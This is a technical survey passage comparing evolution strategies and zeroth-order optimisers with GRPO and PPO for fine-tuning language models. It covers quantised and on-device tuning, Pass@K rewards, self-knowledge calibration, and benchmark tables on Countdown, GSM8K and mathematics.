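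Answer length similarly matters less than the token count suggests, because a pretrained model is nearly certain of most tokens. Measured at the model's logits, each token adds an average of 1 − Σp² to the variance of the policy gradient's second factor, where p is the probability of each possible token. An even choice between two tokens adds 0.5, while a choice that is 99% certain adds about 0.02. An answer with 100 even choices and 900 choices that are 99% certain adds about 68, compared with 500 if all 1,000 choices were even.

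Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that policy gradients work less well as models concentrate probability on fewer tokens. They suggest that this makes the reward landscape more jagged, and that adding noise to the weights smooths it more reliably than sampling tokens does. If so, ES should gain an advantage as models grow. Policy gradients do get less signal from a model with very concentrated probabilities, because its answers to a question are often all right or all wrong. Qiu and colleagues say their hypothesis still needs direct evidence.

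One restriction in Vemula and colleagues' analysis also doesn't apply to language models. Their action-space method could not use mirrored pairs, because a controller in a random environment can't be sure of reaching the same state twice. When a language model works alone on a problem, the state is the text so far, so a training program can restart from any token and compare several continuations. This gives policy gradients a way to locate the mistake at token 400, but it requires generating more text.

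### Why mirrored pairs stop helping

ES can use mirrored pairs, but Ba and colleagues found that the pairs did not improve its results on GSM8K when the versions with and without them used the same number of perturbed models.

The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so subtraction removes only the noise that the scores share. Ba and colleagues measured how much noise they share, using a model with 1.5 billion weights and a σ of 0.001. The last column of the table gives the variance of the difference as a multiple of the variance of one score.

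| What the two perturbed models are scored on | Correlation of the scores | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on fixed sentiment examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Fresh GSM8K answers, same random seed | 0.13 | 1.99 |
| Fresh GSM8K answers, different seeds | 0.02 | 2.78 |
| Average log-probability of fixed GSM8K answers | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| GRPO's objective on fixed GSM8K answers | 1.00 | 0.0007 |

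The two evaluations in a pair could instead test two separate directions. The two-point estimate divides the difference by 2σ rather than σ, as the one-point estimate does, which cuts the variance to a quarter. Using the same two evaluations for separate one-point estimates, with a baseline, cuts it to a half. The pair is therefore better only if the last column is below 2. On fresh answers with a shared seed it is 1.99, a tie, which matches the training result. The 2.78 is probably inflated by chance, since the test used only four directions and unrelated scores of equal variance would give 2.

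The last two rows show that the problem comes from having each perturbed model write its own answer. Ba and colleagues instead generated answers once with the unperturbed model, froze them, and had each perturbed model recompute their probabilities. The models' scores then rose and fell almost together. When the models write their own answers, two models' answers diverge after the first token that differs, and one may be right and the other wrong for reasons unrelated to the direction being tested.

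With smaller perturbations, the two answers in a pair diverge later. But even with a shared seed and a σ of 0.0003, the variance of the difference between their scores was still 1.94 times that of one score. Pairing clearly helped only at a σ of 0.0001, where the reward also changes less and Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku runs trained badly.

Keeping the sampled answers fixed would restore the advantage of paired evaluations, because a zeroth-order optimiser could compute GRPO's objective on the same texts at both points. This would amount to running GRPO without backpropagation. The randomness would again come from sampling tokens, and the optimiser would still have to estimate the gradient from a few random directions.

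### Rewarding a set of answers

ES needs only one number per perturbed model, so that number can measure a property of a set of answers that no single answer has. One example is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a question with probability p, its Pass@K on that question is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Suppose model X solves one question 90% of the time and never solves another question, while model Y solves each 40% of the time. X has the better average accuracy, 45% against 40%. But with eight attempts per question, X still solves only the first, so its Pass@8 is 50%, while Y's is 98%. A reward for each separate answer favours X, although Y is more useful to someone who can check several attempts.

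ES can optimise Pass@K by having each perturbed model generate K answers to every question and giving it a score of 1 for each question with at least one right answer. The model has to sample its answers, because greedy decoding would produce the same answer K times. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL can optimise Pass@K directly and describe GRPO's inability to do so as a known limitation.

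This limitation comes from GRPO's formula, not from policy gradients in general. The slope of Pass@K with respect to p is K(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹, so a policy-gradient method could multiply each question's ordinary gradient by that factor. For K = 8, the factor is 5.6 for a question the model solves 5% of the time and less than one millionth for a question it solves 90% of the time. A developer would have to estimate p for each question and build the weighting into the training program, whereas ES requires changing only the scoring program.

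### Rewarding two answers together

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used ES with a reward that depends on two separate conversations. In one, the model answers a trivia question. In the other, it says only whether it knows the answer, without seeing its first reply. The method, called ESMA, scores the two replies jointly:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
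|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 2 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

The reward is one point for a correct answer plus one for an accurate self-report. Rewarding only the self-report would let a model get full marks by answering every question wrongly and claiming ignorance. Under the joint reward, that strategy gets half marks. A model that claims to know the answer gets 2c points on average, where c is its chance of being right, and a model that claims ignorance always gets 1. The best policy is therefore to claim knowledge whenever c is above one half.

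Park and colleagues measured self-knowledge with d′, a statistic from psychology that compares how often the model claims to know the questions it gets right with how often it claims to know those it gets wrong. A value of 0 means the claims carry no information, and a value of about 1 is moderate. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B claimed to know 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, giving a d′ of 0.29. After ESMA, it claimed to know 71% and 31%, and d′ was 1.02. d′ also rose from 0.20 to 0.93 on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 0.64 to 0.94 on one with 7 billion.

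The improvement carried over to settings that ESMA had not trained on. Park and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach the 1.5-billion-weight model invented facts, then ran ESMA on ordinary trivia. On questions about the invented facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, still well below the model's score on ordinary trivia. The rise shows that the model had learned more than just which real-world topics tend to be familiar.

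Park and colleagues chose ES, arguing that backpropagation can't compute gradients across independent runs of a model. That is true of exact derivatives, but a policy gradient doesn't need them. It could treat the two replies as a single episode and multiply the log-probability gradients of both by the joint reward. The extra noise would be modest, since both replies are only a few tokens long.

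## Tuning on inference hardware and in quantised models

A zeroth-order method needs only a score for each changed version of the model, so in principle any machine that can run a model can also tune it. This could matter most for phones and other small devices, which often run quantised models on software built only for inference.

### What forward-only training removes

A forward-only method stores no activations for a backward pass and sends no gradients between GPUs. When eight GPUs train copies of a 7-billion-weight model with backpropagation, they must combine eight 14 GB gradients at every update, while with ES they exchange only seeds and scores.

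Forward-only training also removes the need for separate training software. Reinforcement learning normally uses an inference engine to generate answers quickly and a training program to compute gradients, and the developer has to copy the new weights to the inference engine after each update. Many devices have no training program. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) audited ten other programs for running models and found that only one had an accelerated routine for the backward computation.

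Backpropagation usually needs high-precision weights, because a gradient descent step changes each weight by far less than the gap between adjacent 4-bit values. A zeroth-order method can evaluate a model in whatever format the model runs in, but it still needs a way to store small updates.

### What it costs instead

The main drawback of these methods is the extra forward passes they need. In the OPT-13B comparison, MeZO needed about 43 times as much computation as backpropagation, and Li and colleagues describe ES as less sample-efficient than gradient-based training.

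An inference server normally loads its weights once, but an ES run with Qiu and colleagues' settings tests 15,000 versions of the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, the GPUs write 210 TB of perturbed weights over the run, and as much again to undo the changes. Sending seeds instead of weights avoids the network traffic, but each GPU still has to generate the noise and write the result, which can take longer than running the model when the texts are short. The server also can't reuse cached results for a shared prompt across versions, because those results depend on the weights.

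Low-rank perturbations such as EGGROLL's avoid most of this rewriting because a server can apply them in batches on top of the same base weights.

### Why rounding defeats the gradient

A quantised weight is a small integer multiplied by a scale shared by a group of weights. If 4-bit weights cover the range from −0.1 to 0.1, neighbouring values are about 0.013 apart. Suppose the training program keeps a precise copy of a weight and rounds it before each forward pass. A small change to the copy usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the slope of the loss is zero. At the points where the rounded value does change, the loss jumps and has no slope.

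Developers backpropagate through rounding with the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass but ignores the rounding in the backward pass. This biases the gradient, and the error grows as the quantisation grid gets coarser. *QuZO* compares this approach with a zeroth-order method on LLaMA2-7B, using 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Low-precision backpropagation scored 30.0 on SQuAD and 10.1 on DROP, while QuZO scored 68.1 and 21.8. Ordinary backpropagation on the unquantised model scored 90.7 and 51.4, so QuZO outperformed only a much weaker form of backpropagation.

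*Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) uses the gradient to decide which 4-bit candidates to sample, then selects among them by their actual loss after rounding. This improved 4-bit tuning on reasoning and instruction-following tasks, but it requires backpropagation.

### Perturbations that survive rounding

Rounding also causes problems for zeroth-order methods. A typical noise scale of 0.001 is one thirteenth of the gap between the 4-bit values above, so rounding to the nearest value would erase nearly all the noise. The perturbed models would then be identical and their scores would tie.

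QuZO uses stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the average equals the unrounded value. It rounds noise of 0.3 grid steps to one step with 30% probability and to zero otherwise. In the 4-bit example, about 6% of the weights would move by a full step and the rest would not change.

Randomly rounding the noise to whole steps biases the gradient estimate, because the program uses the noise twice. It adds the noise to the weights, and later multiplies it by the score difference to get the update. For noise of 0.3 steps, the product of the two uses should be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the program uses the same rounded number both times, the product is either 0 or 1 and averages 0.3. QuZO therefore rounds the noise twice, independently, so the product averages 0.09. In 4-bit training of OPT-1.3B on DROP, training with a single rounding failed to converge, while training with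 two roundings reached a loss similar to that of 8-bit training.

### Evolution strategies on integer weights, step by step

Rounding can also erase an update. If the optimiser computes a change of 0.2 grid steps for a weight, rounding to the nearest integer gives zero, and the weight never moves even if every update repeats that change. Stochastic rounding would move the weight correctly on average, but its random errors add up over a run. *Quantized Evolution Strategies* (Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu, 2026) presents QES, a method that works directly on the integers (0 to 15 in a 4-bit model) and carries the lost fraction forward to later updates.

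```
e ← 0 for every weight
repeat:
    for each seed i:
        δ_i ← σ · noise(seed i), stochastically rounded to integers
        W′ ← W + δ_i, except where that would leave the allowed range
        R_i ← reward of the model with weights W′
    normalise the rewards
    g ← (1/(Nσ)) Σ R_i δ_i
    u ← α·g + γ·e
    Δ ← u rounded to the nearest integer
    e ← u − Δ
    W ← W + Δ
```

The residual e holds what rounding has left out so far, and γ, usually 0.9, shrinks older residuals. The table shows one weight for which αg is 0.2 at every update.

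| Update | αg | Carried over (0.9 × e) | Total u | Change in the integer | New residual e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.380 | 0 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.342 | 0.542 | +1 | −0.458 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.412 | −0.212 | 0 | −0.212 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.191 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.009 |

The weight moves again at update 8 and then every five updates, which is the right average speed for a push of 0.2.

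Xu and colleagues round the noise once and use it for both purposes. This matters less here because the noise has the same scale in grid steps on every weight, so the overestimate is also the same everywhere and only lengthens the update step.

They also prove that the integer weights stay within half a grid step of where unrounded updates would take them. The proof leaves out the decay γ, so it doesn't cover the method as they ran it. With γ at 0.9, a constant update of size a accumulates to at most 10a, so an update below 0.05 grid steps can't reach the 0.5 needed to move the weight on its own. Noise in the estimates will sometimes carry it over the threshold.

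### Replaying the residuals

Storing the residuals would cancel the memory saved by quantisation. At 2 bytes per weight, the residuals for a 3-billion-weight model take 6 GB, while its 4-bit weights take 1.5 GB. QES instead stores the seeds and rewards of the last 50 updates, which take a few kilobytes, and recomputes the residuals from them at every update. The recomputation starts with residuals of zero, which causes little error because a residual from 50 updates ago has decayed to 0.5% of its original size.

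The replay is slightly inexact because it checks the limits of the range against the current weights instead of the weights at the time of each update. Only about 1% of the weights change at each update, and at most about 1 in 7,000 of those reaches a limit. The larger drawback is the computation. With a population of 30, replaying 50 updates means regenerating 1,500 perturbations before each new step. Xu and colleagues found that a window of 20 updates cut this work by 60% but lowered a 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy from 16.0% to 14.75%.

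The tests of QES used Countdown, a number puzzle, with 300 updates per run. Scores are accuracy in percent. The W8A8 format uses 8 bits for each weight and activation.

| Model | Format | Untuned | QuZO | QES, stored residuals | QES, replayed residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4-bit | 3.50 | 5.25 | 18.05 | 16.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8-bit | 4.20 | 4.50 | 22.10 | 26.35 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | W8A8 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 15.25 | 15.35 |
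| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit | 2.80 | 14.25 | 33.50 | 31.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8-bit | 4.50 | 15.85 | 33.30 | 37.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | W8A8 | 8.20 | 10.75 | 31.70 | 21.35 |

QES clearly beats QuZO in every row. Xu and colleagues describe the replay as nearly perfect, but it comes within about 2 points of the version with stored residuals in only three of the six rows. Replaying lowered accuracy by 10 points on the larger W8A8 model and raised it by 4 points on both 8-bit models, though there is no reason for an approximation to improve accuracy. Differences of a few points between runs are therefore probably noise. The comparison also leaves out ES on the unquantised models, so it doesn't show how much the integer weights reduce accuracy.

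Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) presents QES as a way to improve quantised models directly where people use them. The evidence so far comes from one puzzle and two models of at most 3 billion weights.

### Tuning only part of a quantised model

A simpler approach, used by a method called QZO, is to keep the integers fixed and tune the scales. If a group of weights has the integers 3, −1 and 2 and a scale of 0.020, the weights are 0.060, −0.020 and 0.040. Raising the scale to 0.022 makes them 0.066, −0.022 and 0.044. The scale is an ordinary high-precision number, so small changes to it aren't rounded away, but the weights in a group can only grow or shrink together.

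*TerMeZO* (Sifaou, Katti and colleagues, 2026) tested QZO on BitNet models, whose weights are almost all −1, 0 or 1. Tuning such a model normally requires storing a high-precision copy of every weight, called a latent weight, and rounding it during each forward pass. MeZO therefore loses much of its memory advantage. On Falcon-E-3B, MeZO used 6.28 GB, compared with 1.24 GB for running the model and 28.5 GB for backpropagation.

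TerMeZO keeps latent copies only of the weights that noise is likely to flip. A latent weight becomes 1 above a threshold τ, −1 below −τ and 0 in between, where τ is half the average absolute value in that matrix. If τ is 0.01 and the noise scale is 0.001, a latent weight of 0.0101 will flip between 0 and 1 under almost half of all perturbations. One at 0.05 is 40 noise scales from the threshold and will never flip, so perturbing it only adds noise to the update. TerMeZO tunes the 1% or 5% of latent weights closest to a threshold, along with the few parts of the model that stay in high precision. It selects the latent weights before training and freezes any that later drift too far from their threshold.

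On six classification tasks with a 2-billion-weight BitNet model, scale tuning with QZO averaged 82.7%, nearly as high as the other methods that avoid backpropagation, MeZO (84.3%) and TerMeZO (84.6%). Backpropagation averaged 86.6%. The methods differed more on harder tasks. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the percentage of programming problems solved on HumanEval after tuning on a set of coding instructions.

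| Method | 1 billion weights, GSM8K | 1 billion weights, HumanEval | 3 billion weights, GSM8K | 3 billion weights, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 14.0 | 17.1 | 20.0 | 37.8 |
| QZO (scales only) | 18.6 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 42.0 |
| MeZO | 32.6 | 25.6 | 45.3 | 42.7 |
| TerMeZO, 5% of latent weights | 31.8 | 24.4 | 44.4 | 43.3 |
| Backpropagation | 37.7 | 32.9 | 57.4 | 49.4 |

QZO gained only 3 to 5 points on GSM8K, where TerMeZO gained 18 to 24. Sifaou and colleagues conclude that scale tuning works when the model already has the required knowledge but is too restrictive when the model has to learn more. On the larger model, TerMeZO achieved 65% of backpropagation's gain on GSM8K, which is better than many earlier results would suggest for zeroth-order tuning on mathematics. On HumanEval, the three zeroth-order methods differ by at most two of the 164 problems on the larger model.

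Sifaou and colleagues also argue that TerMeZO lets a developer tune a larger model in the same memory. The 3-billion-weight model tuned with TerMeZO beats the 1-billion-weight model tuned with backpropagation, for which backpropagation needed 16 GB. But on HumanEval, the larger model was already ahead before tuning. TerMeZO's lowest memory figure, 1.36 GB, is for tuning 1% of the latent weights, while the scores above are for 5%, which takes about a third of MeZO's memory. The measurements were made on an H100 with custom software, not on a small device.

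*End-to-End On-Device Quantization-Aware Training for LLMs at Inference Cost* (2025) keeps two of the attention matrices in each layer in full precision and tunes them, while quantising and freezing most of the rest of the model. This fits OPT-13B into 6.8 GB, whereas its 16-bit weights alone would take 26 GB.

### Distilling a 7-billion-weight model into 8 bits

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to repair a model that quantisation had damaged. They converted the weights of a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model to 8-bit integers, with a separate scale for each channel of a weight matrix. They then used distillation to train the 8-bit model to reproduce the original's predictions on GSM8K texts, scoring it by how closely the predictions matched. EGGROLL estimated the gradient from these scores and passed it to Adam. In runs with three random seeds, the 8-bit model recovered the ability to solve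 some GSM8K problems.

EGGROLL suits integer weights because each layer can compute the noise as a separate low-rank term. The noise therefore doesn't have to be rounded to the 8-bit grid while the model is being scored, although the final update does.

The experiment shows that ES can usefully change the integer weights of a model this large, but the recovery was partial. The task was also favourable, since the texts were fixed and the original model supplied a smooth target at every token. In practice a developer would first try a better quantisation method. Xu and colleagues note that established methods reach 3 or 4 bits with negligible loss of performance.

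### Results on phones

Complete tuning runs on phones are rare with any method. According to *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, earlier work had tuned only models with about 1 billion weights on a phone, and had timed only single training steps for models with several billion.

The most detailed results use backpropagation. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA corrections on two OnePlus phones with 16 GB of memory. The main work ran on the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built to multiply matrices for inference. A LoRA training step multiplies by the frozen weights three times: once in the forward pass, once when recomputing activations and once in the backward pass. The NPU's software already handled forward products. Zheng and colleagues added the backward one, which uses the same stored weights with the roles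 of the inputs swapped. This required fairly little new software, at least for LoRA.

They also trained the same corrections with MeZO, but on a desktop graphics card. The task, LaMP-2, was to choose a tag for a film based on a user's earlier choices. Scores are percentage accuracy on 692 examples.

| Model | Untuned | MeZO, desktop card | Backpropagation, phone | Backpropagation, desktop card (average of two seeds) | Hours on the phone |
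|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31.8 | 37.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.9 | 37.0 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.2 | 34.8 | 61.1 | 61.2 | 5.0 |

MeZO barely improved on the untuned models, even though the table shows its best result from several step sizes and checkpoints. Part of the gap may come from LoRA, whose new matrices start out untrained. Malladi and Gao advise against using MeZO in that situation. In Sifaou and colleagues' classification tests, MeZO with LoRA averaged 62.7%, about 22 points below MeZO on all the weights, but they restricted the LoRA matrices to −1, 0 and 1, which probably made the result worse.

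MeZO would also have taken longer on the phone. Its best Qwen3.5-2B result needed 5,000 steps. If each step used eight examples, as the backpropagation runs did, that is 80,000 forward passes over single examples. One epoch of backpropagation needed the equivalent of about 11,500.

Memory, energy and heat limit backpropagation on a phone. In a test of overnight personalisation, Zheng and colleagues tuned a 4-billion-weight model on 882 examples, which took 7.8 to 9 hours with an external cooler. The training program needed up to 4.6 GB of memory on top of 4.7 GB for the weights. At the measured 0.23 joules per token, the run used about 94 watt-hours, or roughly three charges of the phone's battery. Without the cooler, pauses to prevent overheating slowed training to 53% of its cooled speed, so the run would take about 15 hours.

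The forward-only systems MobiZO and MobiEdit run their updates through mobile inference engines on phones, but Zheng and colleagues did not compare against them. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* finds that MeZO gives better accuracy than backpropagation within a fixed memory limit if it has enough time. On these phones, time, heat and energy were the binding limits for models of up to 4 billion weights, rather than memory, and MeZO's extra forward passes increase all three.

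## Accuracy of evolution strategies against PPO and GRPO

On a server, memory and heat matter less than on a phone, so the choice between ES and policy gradients depends more on the accuracy each reaches with the same number of answers, amount of computation or time. ES uses less computation per answer because the model only has to write the answer, while GRPO also has to process it again and backpropagate through it. Ba and colleagues estimate that a GRPO answer takes four times the computation of an ES answer of the same length. This probably underestimates GRPO's computation, because they count only one forward pass through the tuned model, although GRPO uses one to write the answer and another to train on it.

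### Countdown and the choice of baseline

Qiu and colleagues let each method generate 3 million answers per run on Countdown. Each trained on 200 puzzles, and the table gives accuracy in percent on 2,000 others. TinyZero and GRPO-Zero are small open-source programs, and VERL is a production-grade library. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

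| Model | Untuned | PPO (TinyZero) | GRPO (GRPO-Zero) | GRPO (VERL) | Dr. GRPO (VERL) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
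| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

The GRPO-Zero column shows accuracy with groups of 30 answers. With groups of 8, accuracy was within 1.6 points of that on every model, and it was only 0.3% on the smallest.

ES scored highest on all seven models. Its lead over the best reinforcement learning result averaged 7 points and ranged from 16.7 on Qwen2.5-3B to 0.9 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The 0.9-point lead is within the margin of error for 2,000 puzzles.

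ES's lead over GRPO depends heavily on the GRPO implementation. On the smallest model, ES is about 30 times as accurate as GRPO-Zero but only slightly more accurate than the VERL version of GRPO. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the VERL version scores 13 points higher than GRPO-Zero, a gap twice as large as ES's lead over the best baseline.

Qiu and colleagues also tuned the methods differently. They used one ES setting for all seven models, but for PPO and the GRPO-Zero runs they tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty on each model. They ran VERL, usually the stronger baseline, with its standard settings for mathematics. Their results are good evidence that ES works well on Countdown with little tuning, but weaker evidence that it beats well-tuned reinforcement learning. The task is also unusual for policy gradients, since each of the 200 training puzzles received about 15,000 answers.

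Sarkar and colleagues gave EGGROLL and GRPO equal time instead. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight RWKV-7 model on Countdown on a single GPU, with three random seeds for each method. EGGROLL completed 618 updates and GRPO 915, but EGGROLL fits 16 times as many parallel answers on the GPU. If each update used one full batch, EGGROLL learned from about 630,000 answers and GRPO from about 59,000. Sarkar and colleagues describe EGGROLL as competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. Their comparison is useful to a developer who has one GPU, but it doesn't show which method learns more per answer. GRPO would do better in the same time if its software generated more answers at once and backpropagated through them in smaller batches.

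### Four tasks with both methods tuned

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) searched for good settings for both methods on Qwen3-4B. They trained on 200 examples per task and tested on 2,000 others (500 for mathematics). ES used 30 perturbed models per update.

| Task | Untuned | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
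| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ (yes or no from a passage) | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| Average | 57.4 | 76.2 | 75.7 | 79.3 |

After 100 updates, ES matched GRPO on average but trailed it by nearly 7 points on chemistry. After 300, ES led on every task by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The table reports two training lengths for ES but only one for GRPO, so some of the final lead may come from longer training. When Hoy and colleagues trained on the tasks one after another, the longer ES runs also caused the model to lose accuracy on earlier tasks.

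On Countdown, ES led by 0.6 to 4.1 points here, compared with 16.7 points on the similarly sized Qwen2.5-3B. The models and GRPO settings both differ, but the smaller lead is consistent with weak baselines explaining part of the larger one.

### Published mathematics models and puzzles

Qiu and colleagues used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems, and compared it with three models released by other groups. SimpleRL-Zero was trained on MATH with GRPO, Oat-Zero on MATH with Dr. GRPO, and OpenReasoner-Zero on a different dataset with PPO.

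Averaged over five benchmarks, the untuned model scored 26.5%, OpenReasoner-Zero 40.8%, SimpleRL-Zero 45.1% and Oat-Zero 49.6%. The three ES checkpoints that Qiu and colleagues present scored 45.6%, 46.6% and 48.3%, all higher than OpenReasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zero but lower than Oat-Zero. Qiu and colleagues had no validation set, so they picked the ES checkpoints by their scores on the test benchmarks, a method they describe as standard practice. This probably makes the ES scores slightly too high. AIME 2024, one of the benchmarks, has only 30 problems, so the gap there between 20.0% and 33.3% is four problems.

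Qiu and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning in their two puzzle experiments. ES raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 4 by 4 Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, using 800 training puzzles and 2,500 updates, or 64 million answers in total. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, where the model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Qiu and colleagues cite a report that GRPO gained little on ARC-AGI, but that isn't a matched comparison. The experiments therefore show that ES can improve accuracy on these puzzles, but not whether it does so more than GRPO.

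### Entropy collapse

Policy-gradient methods can make individual answers more accurate while narrowing the range of answers the model gives. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and a sharp fall in entropy during training is called entropy collapse.

Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 50% of the time, solves it by a rare method 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. The average reward is 0.6, so both methods have an advantage of 0.4. But GRPO reinforces a method only when the model uses it, so it reinforces the common method five times as often. In 43% of groups of eight answers, none uses the rare method. Over many updates, the common method replaces the rare one. This doesn't reduce accuracy on this problem, but it does on another that only the rare method can solve.

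Ba and colleagues quote a formula for a small policy-gradient step of size α:

change in entropy ≈ −α Cov(log p, pA)

where p is the probability of a token and A its advantage. Entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also tend to be the well-rewarded ones, which is usual once a model is fairly good at a task.

Ba and colleagues tracked the entropy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while training the model on GSM8K. Entropy fell substantially under GRPO and only modestly under ES.

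### One answer or thirty-two

Ba and colleagues then compared the two methods at equal estimated computation. Each ES update used 32 perturbed models and each GRPO update sampled 8 answers per problem, on the same 64 problems. Three models trained on GSM8K for two passes, with scores averaged over GSM8K and five other tasks. The fourth, a distilled reasoning model from DeepSeek, trained for one pass on DeepScaleR, a set of harder mathematics problems, with scores averaged over four competition benchmarks. Its GRPO version was an existing checkpoint from an earlier project.

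| Model | Pass@1, untuned | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, ES | Pass@32, untuned | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO did better on Pass@1 for all four models, while ES did better on Pass@16 and Pass@32. After GRPO tuning, the three GSM8K models scored below their untuned versions on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons.

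ES learned the training task, GSM8K, less well than GRPO did. GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 7.8 points and ES raised it by 2.9. On Llama-3.2-3B the gains were 7.0 and 3.9. Qwen2.5-7B was already at 91.8%, and ES lowered it to 91.0%, which matches the slight fall in its average Pass@1. A model that has learned less will naturally keep more of its original variety, so a fairer test would stop GRPO early, at the same Pass@1 as ES. But learning less can't be the whole explanation, because ES raised Pass@32 above the untuned model in all four cases, though by only 0.1 to 1.8 points.

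Ba and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the better Pass@K. If one perturbed model solves a problem 20% of the time and another 60%, taking one answer from each gives a 68% chance that at least one is correct. Taking two answers from a single model with a 40% success rate gives a 64% chance. This explains an advantage for the population, but the developer keeps only the updated model. They prove that the advantage carries over if the updated model's success rates are close enough to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the population. The theorem is weak support for the measured gains because this condition is extremely strict. For a 2-point gain in Pass@32, the average KL divergence between the two sets of success rates would have to be below one millionth.

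Pass@32 is useful only when something can check the answers. Without a checker, a developer can take the most common of the 32 answers, but most of the ES advantage then disappears. By that measure, ES beat GRPO by 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 points on the two Qwen models and the DeepSeek model, and lost by 0.6 on Llama. Ba and colleagues sampled every model at the same temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. A higher temperature might recover some of GRPO's lost variety but make each answer less accurate.

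### Running one method after the other

Since GRPO was better on Pass@1 and ES on Pass@32, Ba and colleagues tried combining them. They kept the total number of updates the same and gave half to each method, testing both orders.

Combining ES and GRPO worked best on the DeepSeek model. ES followed by GRPO reached 52.3% on Pass@1, close to the 52.9% of GRPO alone, and 79.2% on Pass@32, slightly above the 78.9% of ES alone. GRPO followed by ES reached 51.6% on Pass@1 and 78.2% on Pass@32.

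The GSM8K runs were less encouraging. On Llama-3.2-3B, ES followed by GRPO scored 76.5% on Pass@32, lower than GRPO alone and 2.1 points below the untuned model. GRPO followed by ES scored 78.5%, still well below ES alone. With ES followed by GRPO, Pass@32 on GPQA also fell from 90.4% to 79.3%, so half a run of GRPO can undo the variety that ES preserved. Ba and colleagues show that the combinations add useful compromises between Pass@1 and Pass@K in three settings they selected. The full results suggest that a developer who cares about only one of the two measures should usually run only the method that scores better on it.

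### Larger models

*Beyond the Best Guess*, from Qiu's laboratory at Cognizant, reports the same pattern on GSM8K with more training, for six Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In each of an ES run's 500 updates, 32 perturbed models each answered 512 problems, for a total of 8.2 million answers, about 17 times as many as in Ba and colleagues' GSM8K runs. GRPO was ahead on single answers, the two methods were typically level at two answers per problem, and ES was ahead beyond that. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, which some developers add to limit the narrowing, so they may show more narrowing than a carefully tuned run would.

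For harder mathematics, the laboratory trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and compared them with published checkpoints. It counted the problems that each 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost the ability to solve after fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Gained, ES | Lost, ES | Gained, Oat-Zero | Lost, Oat-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
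| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

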